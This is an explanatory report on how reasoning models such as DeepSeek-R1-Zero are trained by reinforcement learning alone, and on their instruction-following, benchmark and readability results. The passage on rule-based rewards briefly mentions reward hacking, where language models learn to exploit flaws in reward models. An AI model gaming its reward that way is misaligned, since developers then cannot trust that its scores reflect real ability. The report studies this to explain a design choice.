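# How reasoning models behave as assistants when trained only by reinforcement learning from a base model

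## How a reasoning model is trained without example conversations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat assistants train the model in two broad stages, first on a very large amount of text and then to behave as they want an assistant to behave. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and described how it had made them.

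DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems, a program scored the attempts, and the training made high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek gave it no example conversations and did not train it to refuse anything. R1-Zero can still reply to requests, and its replies are evidence of how helpful or harmless a language model is before it has had any instruction data, and of where that behaviour comes from.

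### From base model to assistant

The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of a text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, but it may also continue with a second question, a row of multiple-choice options or the rest of a web page. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with no text around them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response answered the question, however well or badly, or merely continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, answered least often, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered every time. Base models also have trouble stopping. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025)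 found that early in training they often continued past the answer into irrelevant text until they hit the length limit.

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two steps, which DeepSeek describes in the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts, pairs each with the response it wants, and trains the model to make those responses more probable. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which of several responses is better or safer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to reproduce those judgements, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek used SFT and reinforcement learning to turn V3-Base into its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3.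 The SFT data included writing, factual questions, translation and a category DeepSeek calls "self-cognition", which gave the model examples of how to describe itself.

A model that has gone through all this training will mostly follow instructions, write readably in the user's language, keep a steady identity from one reply to the next, and decline harmful requests. In the rest of this report, "assistant norms" means these behaviours. The list is provisional. I chose each behaviour because developers normally teach it on purpose and testers can look for it in a model that hasn't been taught it.

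DeepSeek left out SFT to improve reasoning, and the lack of assistant training was a side effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) hypothesizes that human-written solutions, which often omit checking and backtracking, would confine the model to human ways of reasoning. Zeng and colleagues later tested a similar idea on the base model Mistral-Small-24B by fine-tuning it on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before starting reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned versions began with higher accuracy than the version that skipped this step but ended with lower accuracy, and 500 steps lowered final accuracy more than 100 did. This gives some independent support for leaving out SFT to get better reasoning.

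### The training of R1-Zero, step by step

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. The company says it used only web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add machine-written text. Some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, however, which is relevant to where assistant behaviour comes from.

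The questions for reinforcement learning all had answers that a program could check. The *Nature* supplement lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming with a further 8,000 bug-fixing tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic puzzles, all in Chinese or English. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. The list may be incomplete for R1-Zero, whose training used 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a pool of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number listed. DeepSeek has not released the data, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes it only as reasoning data from unknown sources. Neither account suggests that R1-Zero's training included ordinary requests for help or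 harmful requests.

Each question went into a fixed prompt template. The template first describes a conversation between a User and an Assistant, in which the Assistant thinks and then answers. It also specifies the tags that must enclose the thinking and the answer. The question comes next, under the User's label, and the prompt ends with the Assistant's label, where the model begins to write.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to 65,536 after step 8,200. The run produced about 5.3 million answers, all written by the model.

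Fixed rules then computed the score, so this is called a "rule-based reward". R1-Zero had two. The accuracy reward in mathematics was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise; for code, a program ran the solution against test cases. The format reward rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the designated tags. DeepSeek added the two with equal weight. It did not use a reward model at this stage because it had seen language models learn to exploit the flaws of reward models over long training runs, a failure known as reward hacking. Judgements about tone, clarity and safety normally enter training through a reward model, so R1-Zero was trained without them. DeepSeek added rewards for language consistency, helpfulness and safety only in the later stages of training R1.

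The last step turns scores into changes in the model. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs an extra network of about the same size to predict how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO does without one by comparing the answers to a question with each other. If the G answers to one question have rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

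A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less so. In the outcome-based version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive line of algebra or to a stray remark.

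Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how far a single update can move the model. The other penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. This penalty was slight for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The set-up therefore did little to keep the finished model writing like V3-Base.

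### Four answers to one question

A small example shows how this affects assistant norms. Suppose the model writes four answers instead of 16, all with the tags in place. Two are correct, one in clear English and one in a mix of English and Chinese. The other two are wrong but polite. Each reward is either 1 or 0.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear English | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
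| Correct, English and Chinese mixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong, courteous | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, courteous | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The totals have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the last column. All four answers receive the same format reward, so it cancels out, and the accuracy scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 alone would give the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces the mixed-language answer as strongly as the clear one. It also makes both courteous answers less likely, including their courteous wording.

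If the mixed-language answer instead leaves out the tags, the totals become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are about +1.7 for the clear answer and −0.6 for each of the others. The correct answer without tags then gets the same advantage as a wrong answer with them. The tags therefore counted heavily in R1-Zero's training, but no other aspect of presentation, such as readability, choice of language or tone, affected the score.

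A reply that refused to solve a mathematics problem would get no accuracy reward, so it would score lower than any correct answer in its group. The training set had no requests that a conventional assistant ought to refuse, so the reward could favour neither compliance nor refusal on such requests. Because training gave R1-Zero no practice with harmful requests, its response to one has to carry over from pretraining or from habits formed on other material.

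An unrewarded trait can still change, because each advantage applies to the whole answer. If correct answers happen to mix languages more often than wrong ones, mixing will increase, and if they mix less often, it will decline. Over many questions, a trait changes according to how strongly it correlates with correctness, even if it doesn't help produce the correct answer. If there is no correlation, the changes tend to cancel out. The example shows only that the reward is not based on assistant norms, not whether a long training run will move the model toward or away from them.

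The training algorithm can itself make a model wordy. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defined it, divides each answer's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the model to write more when it is wrong. They removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and retrained a small Qwen model. Its wrong answers became much shorter, and its accuracy did not suffer. DeepSeek and many others took R1-Zero's increasingly long answers as a sign of deeper thought, but part of the growth may have come from the division by length.

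### The assistant in the template

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example conversations, but it put every question under a preamble that named a User and an Assistant, so the model was always prompted to act as an assistant. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it limited the template to structure to avoid "content-specific biases". The template seems to have avoided biasing the model's methods of reasoning, but it less clearly avoided biasing its conduct. A base model continues a document in keeping with what the document appears to be, and this one appears to be a transcript in which an assistant is about to reply. From the first training step, the model could draw on whatever V3-Base had learned in pretraining about how assistants talk.

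The template had measurable effects before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's template made the Llama and DeepSeek base models answer questions more often instead of continuing them. But it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% with no template to 0.0%. When they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on suitable questions, it ended near 40% with each template. Much of the apparent gain under a poorly suited template came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. The same may be true of following instructions, so a model that improves during training has not necessarily learned to do something new.

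### What the method achieved, and who repeated it

The method worked as a way of producing reasoning. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the most common answer among several attempts was used. Human competitors averaged about 38%. Training used 512 Nvidia H800 processors for roughly 198 hours and cost $202,000 by DeepSeek's estimate, not counting the base model.

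It is less clear how much of this reinforcement learning created. DeepSeek reports that the count of reflective words such as "wait", which the model uses when it stops to reconsider, rose five- to sevenfold in training. But when Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base on MATH problems with R1-Zero's template, it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears among the sampled answers. If all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Zeng and colleagues argue that training does more than reshuffle what the base model could already do. They compared Mistral-Small-24B before and after training, allowing both versions the same number of attempts at each problem. At every number of attempts they tried, up to 128, the share of problems solved at least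 once was 13 to 30 percentage points higher for the trained version. Both findings can be true, since the base model may supply the habit and training may make it frequent and useful. Claims about assistant behaviour in R1-Zero need the same comparison with the base model.

Other groups took up the method within weeks. Researchers call it "zero RL", "RL-Zero" or "R1-Zero-like training"; this report uses "pure RL training". Early open projects included TinyZero, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Logic-RL and DAPO. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight processors. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models from four families on about 8,000 problems each, and accuracy rose in all ten. They dropped the format reward after finding that it penalized weaker models for correct answers in the wrong format. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual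 Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) applied the method to a small model that takes images as well as text, using four processors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still describes the same basic recipe, GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

DeepSeek ran its own repeats, reported in the *Nature* supplement. Its first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and it advises others to start from large base models. But it also succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose that base model because it dates from August 2024, before o1, so its pretraining data could not have included output from any reasoning model. The data could still have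 included output from ordinary chatbots, which had been common on the web for more than a year.

The main weakness of the 2025 replications for studying assistant norms is that most of them start from Qwen2.5. Its base models answer questions unprompted and, according to Zeng and colleagues, are already good at following instructions before any reinforcement learning, because Alibaba used a great deal of synthetic data in pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mathematical versions saw questions and answers joined as continuous text, which would make them "SFT-like" from the outset. If a model built on Qwen2.5 is helpful after pure RL training, it may well have been helpful before. R1-Zero is the better test because its base model, V3-Base, was the least inclined of the six models to answer questions.

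## Scores for following instructions and answering open questions

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on following ordinary instructions or pleasing users, so any skill at following instructions or writing helpful replies came from pretraining or was a by-product of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ran three tests that developers use on chat assistants, IF-Eval, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, on R1-Zero and on each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from R1's training.

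### What the three tests measure

IF-Eval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A prompt might ask for a letter of more than 300 words, or for an answer without commas. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the test as having over 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction, covering length, keywords, format and language. DeepSeek reports the strict score for whole prompts, so a response passes only if it satisfies every instruction in its prompt. The program does not assess quality, so a dull or false letter can pass if it is long enough.

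A high score can also reflect practice on this kind of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with unfamiliar types of constraint. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7 on IF-Eval but only 31.3 on IFBench.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts of the sort people give to assistants, each with a reference response from GPT-4 Turbo. A second language model, the judge, compares the tested model's response with the reference and picks the better one. The score is the percentage of wins, so 50 means the judge picks the tested model's responses as often as the references. Judges tend to favour long responses, so DeepSeek reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often the model would win if both responses were equally long.

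ArenaHard uses 500 harder questions that users asked chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, and its reference responses come from an older version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own answer, then compares the model's response with the reference for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and concision, and gives a verdict on a five-step scale. Because the questions and references differ, ArenaHard scores are not directly comparable with AlpacaEval scores.

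### DeepSeek's five checkpoints

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate checkpoints (Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3) and the finished R1. The last column shows accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

| Checkpoint | Training | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Pure RL on V3-Base | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | SFT of V3-Base on cold-start data | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
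| Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems, from Dev1 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

The cold-start data was a few thousand worked solutions to reasoning problems, which DeepSeek had rewritten for readability. The reinforcement learning that produced Dev2 used rule-based rewards like R1-Zero's, plus a reward for keeping to one language. For Dev3, DeepSeek returned to SFT and mixed in writing and other non-reasoning material. The final run of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general requests, which reward models scored for helpfulness and safety.

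The chat model DeepSeek-V3 was built from the same base model as R1-Zero but received full assistant training. It scores 86.1 on IF-Eval, 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on ArenaHard. R1-Zero passes a little over half as many IF-Eval prompts as DeepSeek-V3, and on AlpacaEval it loses to the reference response about three times in four. On ArenaHard, R1-Zero slightly beats the older GPT-4. Many ArenaHard questions are technical, which probably suits a model trained on mathematics and code.

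R1-Zero answers hard questions about as well as R1 but does much worse when the form of the reply counts, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the shortfall. It scores 88.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 90.8 for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 75.8 against R1's 71.5.

### The effect of a few thousand examples

Dev1 scores 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval and twice as high on AlpacaEval, but 19 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek made both models from V3-Base, and Dev1 never went through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so the lower AIME score doesn't show that learning to follow instructions damaged R1-Zero's reasoning. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset. When the company then trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy rose to 74.0 and the IF-Eval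 score stayed where it was. R1, the final model, scores higher than R1-Zero on both AIME and IF-Eval, so these results don't suggest that a model must give up one ability to get the other.

The gain in instruction following is surprising because the prompts DeepSeek collected for the cold-start data called for reasoning, not for letters, advice or stories. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 refine the reasoning and the final summary. A few thousand such solutions are unlikely to have taught V3-Base how to write a letter. More likely, they taught it to finish its thinking and then give the user a complete, readable reply, using abilities it already had from pretraining.

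V3 had full assistant training, and its style may also have carried over to Dev1 through the text V3 refined. Dev1 is therefore weak evidence about models with no assistant data, since it received some indirectly, but it does show that a small amount of such data can have a large effect.

### Reasoning training and the preference scores

The comparison between Dev1 and Dev2 is the closest the table comes to a before-and-after test of reasoning RL. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points, and the model's percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose from 84.5 to 90.5. IF-Eval changed by 0.3 points. AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8, so the judges' ratings of the replies did not change consistently. DeepSeek concludes that this training had "limited influence on user preference-oriented benchmarks".

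The conclusion that reinforcement learning left helpfulness unchanged may not hold for R1-Zero, because its run started from a very different model. Dev1 already replied to requests in a settled format, while V3-Base often continued the text instead of answering. Reinforcement learning could have taught V3-Base the basic habit of answering, which Dev1 already had.

The last stage had a much larger effect on the judges' scores, raising AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. Some of this gain may be specific to the tests, because DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on pairs of responses that V3 had compared using ArenaHard's own judging prompt. R1 was therefore trained to meet a standard very close to ArenaHard's. On IF-Eval, which a program scores, R1 remains slightly below V3.

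### What is missing from the table

The table has no row for V3-Base, so there is no way to tell whether pure RL training made R1-Zero more or less helpful. Its 46.6 on IF-Eval could be a large improvement on the base model or a decline from it, and the same is true of its other two scores. The later checkpoints don't help, because their training all included some SFT.

Researchers often leave out such a row. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* does not score its own base models before training because they have no chat template. A tester can still put a base model's questions into any template, but the score then depends partly on the template. Liu and colleagues found, using mathematics questions, that a poorly suited template can hide nearly all of a base model's ability.

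A second problem affects the two tests with judges. DeepSeek gave the judges only the final summary of each response, without the chain of thought, so that long reasoning would not sway them. This is reasonable for R1, which writes a full reply after it finishes thinking, but R1-Zero did not do this reliably. DeepSeek mentions, when describing how it prepared the cold-start data, that R1-Zero's summary "only provided the final answer". If a user asked why the sky is blue, R1-Zero might work out a good explanation inside the thinking tags and leave one line outside them, and the judge would see only that line. AlpacaEval's length control compensates for the reply being short, but not for the missing explanation. IF-Eval may have the same problem if the program checks only the summary, because a one-line reply fails any instruction to write at least a certain number of words.

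It is hard to know how many points R1-Zero lost because of this. DeepSeek's remark is about reasoning problems, where the final answer may be a single number. When a user asks for a poem, the final answer is the poem, and the judge would have seen all of it. Still, R1-Zero's AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores probably understate how much useful material its responses contained. They are a fairer measure of what a user would get from a chat program that hides the thinking.

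### Ten base models before and after training

Open replications can supply the comparison that DeepSeek's table lacks. Zeng and colleagues ran IF-Eval on all ten of their base models before and after pure RL training, which rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. These are the strict prompt-level scores:

| Base model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 | 21.8 | +8.3 |
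| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 25.1 | +9.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.5 | 16.3 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 17.4 | 23.5 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.6 | 14.4 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.2 | 20.3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 25.9 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.1 | 17.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.9 | 29.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6 | 31.2 | +6.6 |

All ten scores went up, and the average rose from 16.6 to 22.5. With roughly 500 prompts, chance alone can easily produce a difference of two or three points between two scores at this level, so the smallest gain means little by itself, but it is much harder to explain all ten gains by chance.

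The trained models still follow instructions badly. Qwen2.5-32B scores highest after training, at 31.2, but the version that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions scores about 81 on the same measure. RL alone closed roughly an eighth of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's tuned version.

A higher score also doesn't prove that the models learned to follow instructions. After the same training, Mistral-Small-24B went from 31.7 to 78.8 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25. Mathematics problems did not teach the model law or history, so it must have already had the knowledge but been unable to show it under the test conditions.

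StepFun's *open reasoner zero* page lists an MMLU score of 83.3 for the base model Qwen2.5-32B, while Zeng and colleagues measured 62.7 for the same model and 82.5 after reinforcement learning. Their training seems to have brought out ability that the base model already had and that a different test procedure could measure without reinforcement learning.

Learning to stop could also explain much of the rise on IF-Eval. A base model that runs on past its answer will break a word limit and fail an instruction to end with a particular phrase. It will pass more of these checks if it merely learns to stop. The gains may therefore not reflect broader improvement. Mistral-7B's score rose by 8.3 points, the second-largest increase, yet Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in its long mathematics responses after training.

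The prompts also make the scores harder to interpret. For six of the ten models, including the larger Qwen models, the training prompt began by telling the model it was a helpful assistant and ended by telling it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Zeng and colleagues used the same prompts for evaluation as for training. If they did so on IF-Eval too, the request for a boxed answer would have interfered with many tasks and would partly explain the low scores. The opening line would also have cued the assistant role before any training.

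### Open-Reasoner-Zero

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, many more than Zeng and colleagues used. They used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO and removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model. A program gave a reward of 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

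Their template closely followed DeepSeek's but added an explicit instruction, under the User's label, to put the answer inside the tags. The base models already did this much of the time, and early in training they quickly learned to do it more consistently, without a separate format reward. This is a small example of pure RL training improving obedience to an instruction, but it is a special case because a correct answer outside the tags earned nothing. Most of what users ask of an assistant does not affect the reward in this way.

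Hu and colleagues' tests cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. StepFun, the company behind the project, says that its 32-billion-parameter model surpasses Alibaba's instruction-tuned version "without additional instruction tuning". The StepFun model scores 84.9 against 83.2 on MMLU, and 74.4 against 69.2 on the harder MMLU-Pro. Both tests are multiple choice, so the result does not show that the model is better at following instructions.

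### Instructions attached to mathematics problems

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They built a benchmark, MathIF, by adding instructions to mathematics problems. Its 420 prompts use problems ranging from primary-school level to AIME. Each prompt has one to three constraints from a list of 15, such as answering in a given language, using exactly three bullet points, avoiding commas or repeating the question first. A program checks whether the response meets them.

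The benchmark has two scores. For a prompt with n constraints, let cᵢ be 1 if the response satisfies constraint i and 0 if it does not. Then

hard accuracy = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

soft accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

and Fu and colleagues average each over all the prompts. A response that meets two constraints out of three gets 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. The correctness of the mathematics counts separately.

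To measure the effect of training, they took four Qwen2.5 base models and a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model by GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. They trained a second copy the same way, but added 0.1 to the reward if the response marked off its reasoning with special tokens. They fine-tuned a third copy on 18,000 chains of thought from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table gives hard accuracy as a percentage.

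| Base model | Untrained | Pure RL, correctness only | Pure RL with format reward | SFT on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 8.09 |

With the correctness-only reward, both hard and soft accuracy fell in all four models. Fu and colleagues call the decline slight but consistent and interpret it as a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. However, three of the four declines amount to only two, four and eight prompts out of 420. Only Qwen2.5-7B shows a drop that would be hard to attribute to chance, from 67 prompts to 44, and most of that drop disappeared when the reward included the small bonus for format.

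By the soft measure, SFT on another model's reasoning did more damage than pure RL in all four models. The paper's broader evidence for the loss of control in its title includes sharp falls on IF-Eval in models such as s1-32B, which scores 58.0 compared with 81.0 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it was built on. Those models started with assistant training, so they had instruction-following ability to lose. The four in this experiment were base models without that training, and they scored near the bottom of the scale before reinforcement learning began.

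Fu and colleagues also tested finished models from other groups, two of which can be compared with their base models. Both again score slightly lower on hard accuracy after training. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B scores 13.57, against 15.95 for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Zeng and colleagues' trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 9.05, against 10.00 for the base.

Most models follow constraints more often when the mathematics is easy, but difficulty has little effect on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with ordinary assistant training, meets all the constraints on 71% of primary-school problems and 20% of AIME problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B does so on 13% and 17%. If hard mathematics were what kept it from following the constraints, it should do better on easy problems. The results suggest that it solves each problem in its usual way and sometimes meets the constraints by accident,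 which can easily happen with a constraint such as a minimum word count. Adding constraints also barely changed its accuracy in mathematics, from 52.9% to 51.9%, as one would expect if it largely ignored them.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Pure RL training raised scores on IF-Eval but not on MathIF. Differences between the training runs cannot fully explain this, because the same model, Zeng and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained five points on IF-Eval and lost about one on MathIF.

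The most likely reason is that the tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. IF-Eval gives a base model general requests instead of mathematics problems, and a model that has learned to answer and stop will pass more checks. The Qwen base models already answer mathematics problems nearly every time. They still need to learn to follow the added constraint, and a reward for correctness doesn't encourage that. The reward can even discourage following a constraint, such as writing without commas, if the constraint makes the problem harder to solve.

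Fu and colleagues favour another explanation, that long reasoning puts distance between the instruction and the final answer. They continued reinforcement learning on a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's output, and varied the maximum length of response. Hard accuracy rose from 17.1 to 19.1 with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.3 with a limit of 8,000, while mathematics scores moved in the opposite direction. In a second experiment, they repeated the constraint at the end of the chain of thought, and Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8 to 59.3. The repetition hardly helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose soft accuracy went from 32.3 to 33.1 while its accuracy in mathematics dropped from 51.9% to 30.0%. Distance therefore seems to matter mainly for models that have already learned to follow instructions.

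These base models have at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than V3-Base. R1-Zero's score of 46.6 on IF-Eval is well above any in Zeng and colleagues' table, and the cause could be its size, its longer and more varied training, or a better starting score. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model from its base version, but they assessed only its performance on seven mathematics benchmarks and the quality of its reasoning traces, so their results don't show how well a larger model follows instructions. Their method also included SFT on the model's own shortened solutions, which would have complicated any comparison.

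### Rewarding the instructions themselves

Base models can learn to follow instructions through reinforcement learning without example conversations, even though they score low after training on mathematics. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to base models and rewarded responses that satisfied checkable constraints. On IF-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B reached 88.2, Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8, and OLMo 2 reached only 70.4. Scores were slightly higher when training started from models with assistant training, ranging from 74.5 to 92.2.

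Zeng and colleagues trained the same Llama base model with a reward for correct mathematics, and it scored 25.1. The two experiments used different prompts and training data, so the 63-point gap is only a rough measure, but it is far too large for those differences to be the main cause. In both experiments, a program scored the model's own attempts and nobody supplied example responses, so the main difference was what the program checked. The result is narrow because the higher-scoring model was rewarded for meeting the same general kind of constraint that IF-Eval tests, and a model can meet such constraints without giving a useful reply. Still, for instructions that a program can check, R1-Zero-style training seems to fall short because it doesn't reward following them, since example conversations add only a few points once that reward is present.

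## Analyses of the written output: readability and language mixing

IF-Eval and the judged tests show whether a response passed or won, but show little about how readable it was. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages, and gave both faults as reasons for building R1, but it published no count of either. The evidence comes from DeepSeek's account of how it cleaned up the text, and from researchers who counted language switches or graded chains of thought for legibility.

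### What the faults look like

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero occasionally combined English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The paper does not define poor readability, but DeepSeek's filters give some idea of what it meant. When selecting text from R1-Zero, DeepSeek screened for repetition and mixed languages. From a later checkpoint's output, it also removed chains of thought that contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

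The best-known excerpt, from a version partway through training, is fairly easy to read. The model works through an equation in ordinary English, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the beginning. DeepSeek printed this passage to illustrate reflection, so it is probably not typical of the text DeepSeek found hard to read.

The clearest published examples of language mixing come from a different model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) sorted its switches into four patterns. The most common is a short phrase in the other language, such as the Chinese word for "similar" in an English sentence about triangles. The second is an English technical term, as in "我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法" ("I remember there's a method called polynomial long division").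 The third is a stock phrase such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in otherwise Chinese text. In the fourth, the model changes language altogether after flagging a possible mistake, and often doesn't reach the right answer afterwards.

A reader who knows both languages can follow most of this, but someone who reads only Chinese will miss occasional terms in the first three patterns and everything after the switch in the fourth.

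### How DeepSeek made the text readable

To select R1-Zero's solutions for R1's cold-start data, DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times, then checked the final answers with a mathematics program and used simple rules to detect repetition and mixed languages.

Human annotators then rewrote some of the surviving chains of thought in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results. To fix any remaining language mixing, the company instructed DeepSeek-V3 to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

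DeepSeek also had V3 replace R1-Zero's bare final answers with proper solutions for the user. It prompted V3 to show the key steps and stay faithful to the existing reasoning, without adding new steps or trying to solve the problem itself. For very easy sums, V3 wrote the whole response, reasoning included, from a few short samples.

If V3 followed that prompt, the rewriting changed the presentation of the solutions but not the mathematics. In that case, R1-Zero had already produced the content of a good explanation, at least for the problems that passed the filters, but its training had not rewarded it for making that content readable. DeepSeek describes its motive as "primarily product-driven" and concedes that the raw reasoning may have potential that the human style does not capture. It does not report how many attempts the filters rejected, which would have roughly indicated how often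 R1-Zero's output was unreadable.

The cleaned-up examples did not solve the problem, even with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek sampled from Dev2, the checkpoint trained with both, to build its next dataset. It still found the output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and had to filter again.

### A reward for keeping to one language

The language consistency reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

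language reward = words in the target language / all words

If a chain of thought for an English question contains 340 English words and 60 Chinese words, the reward is 340/400 = 0.85. DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards.

The effect is easiest to see in the earlier example of four answers to one question, two correct and two wrong but polite. Suppose 70% of the words in the mixed-language answer are English and the other three answers are entirely in English.

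| Answer | Accuracy and format | Language | Total | Advantage | Advantage without the language reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
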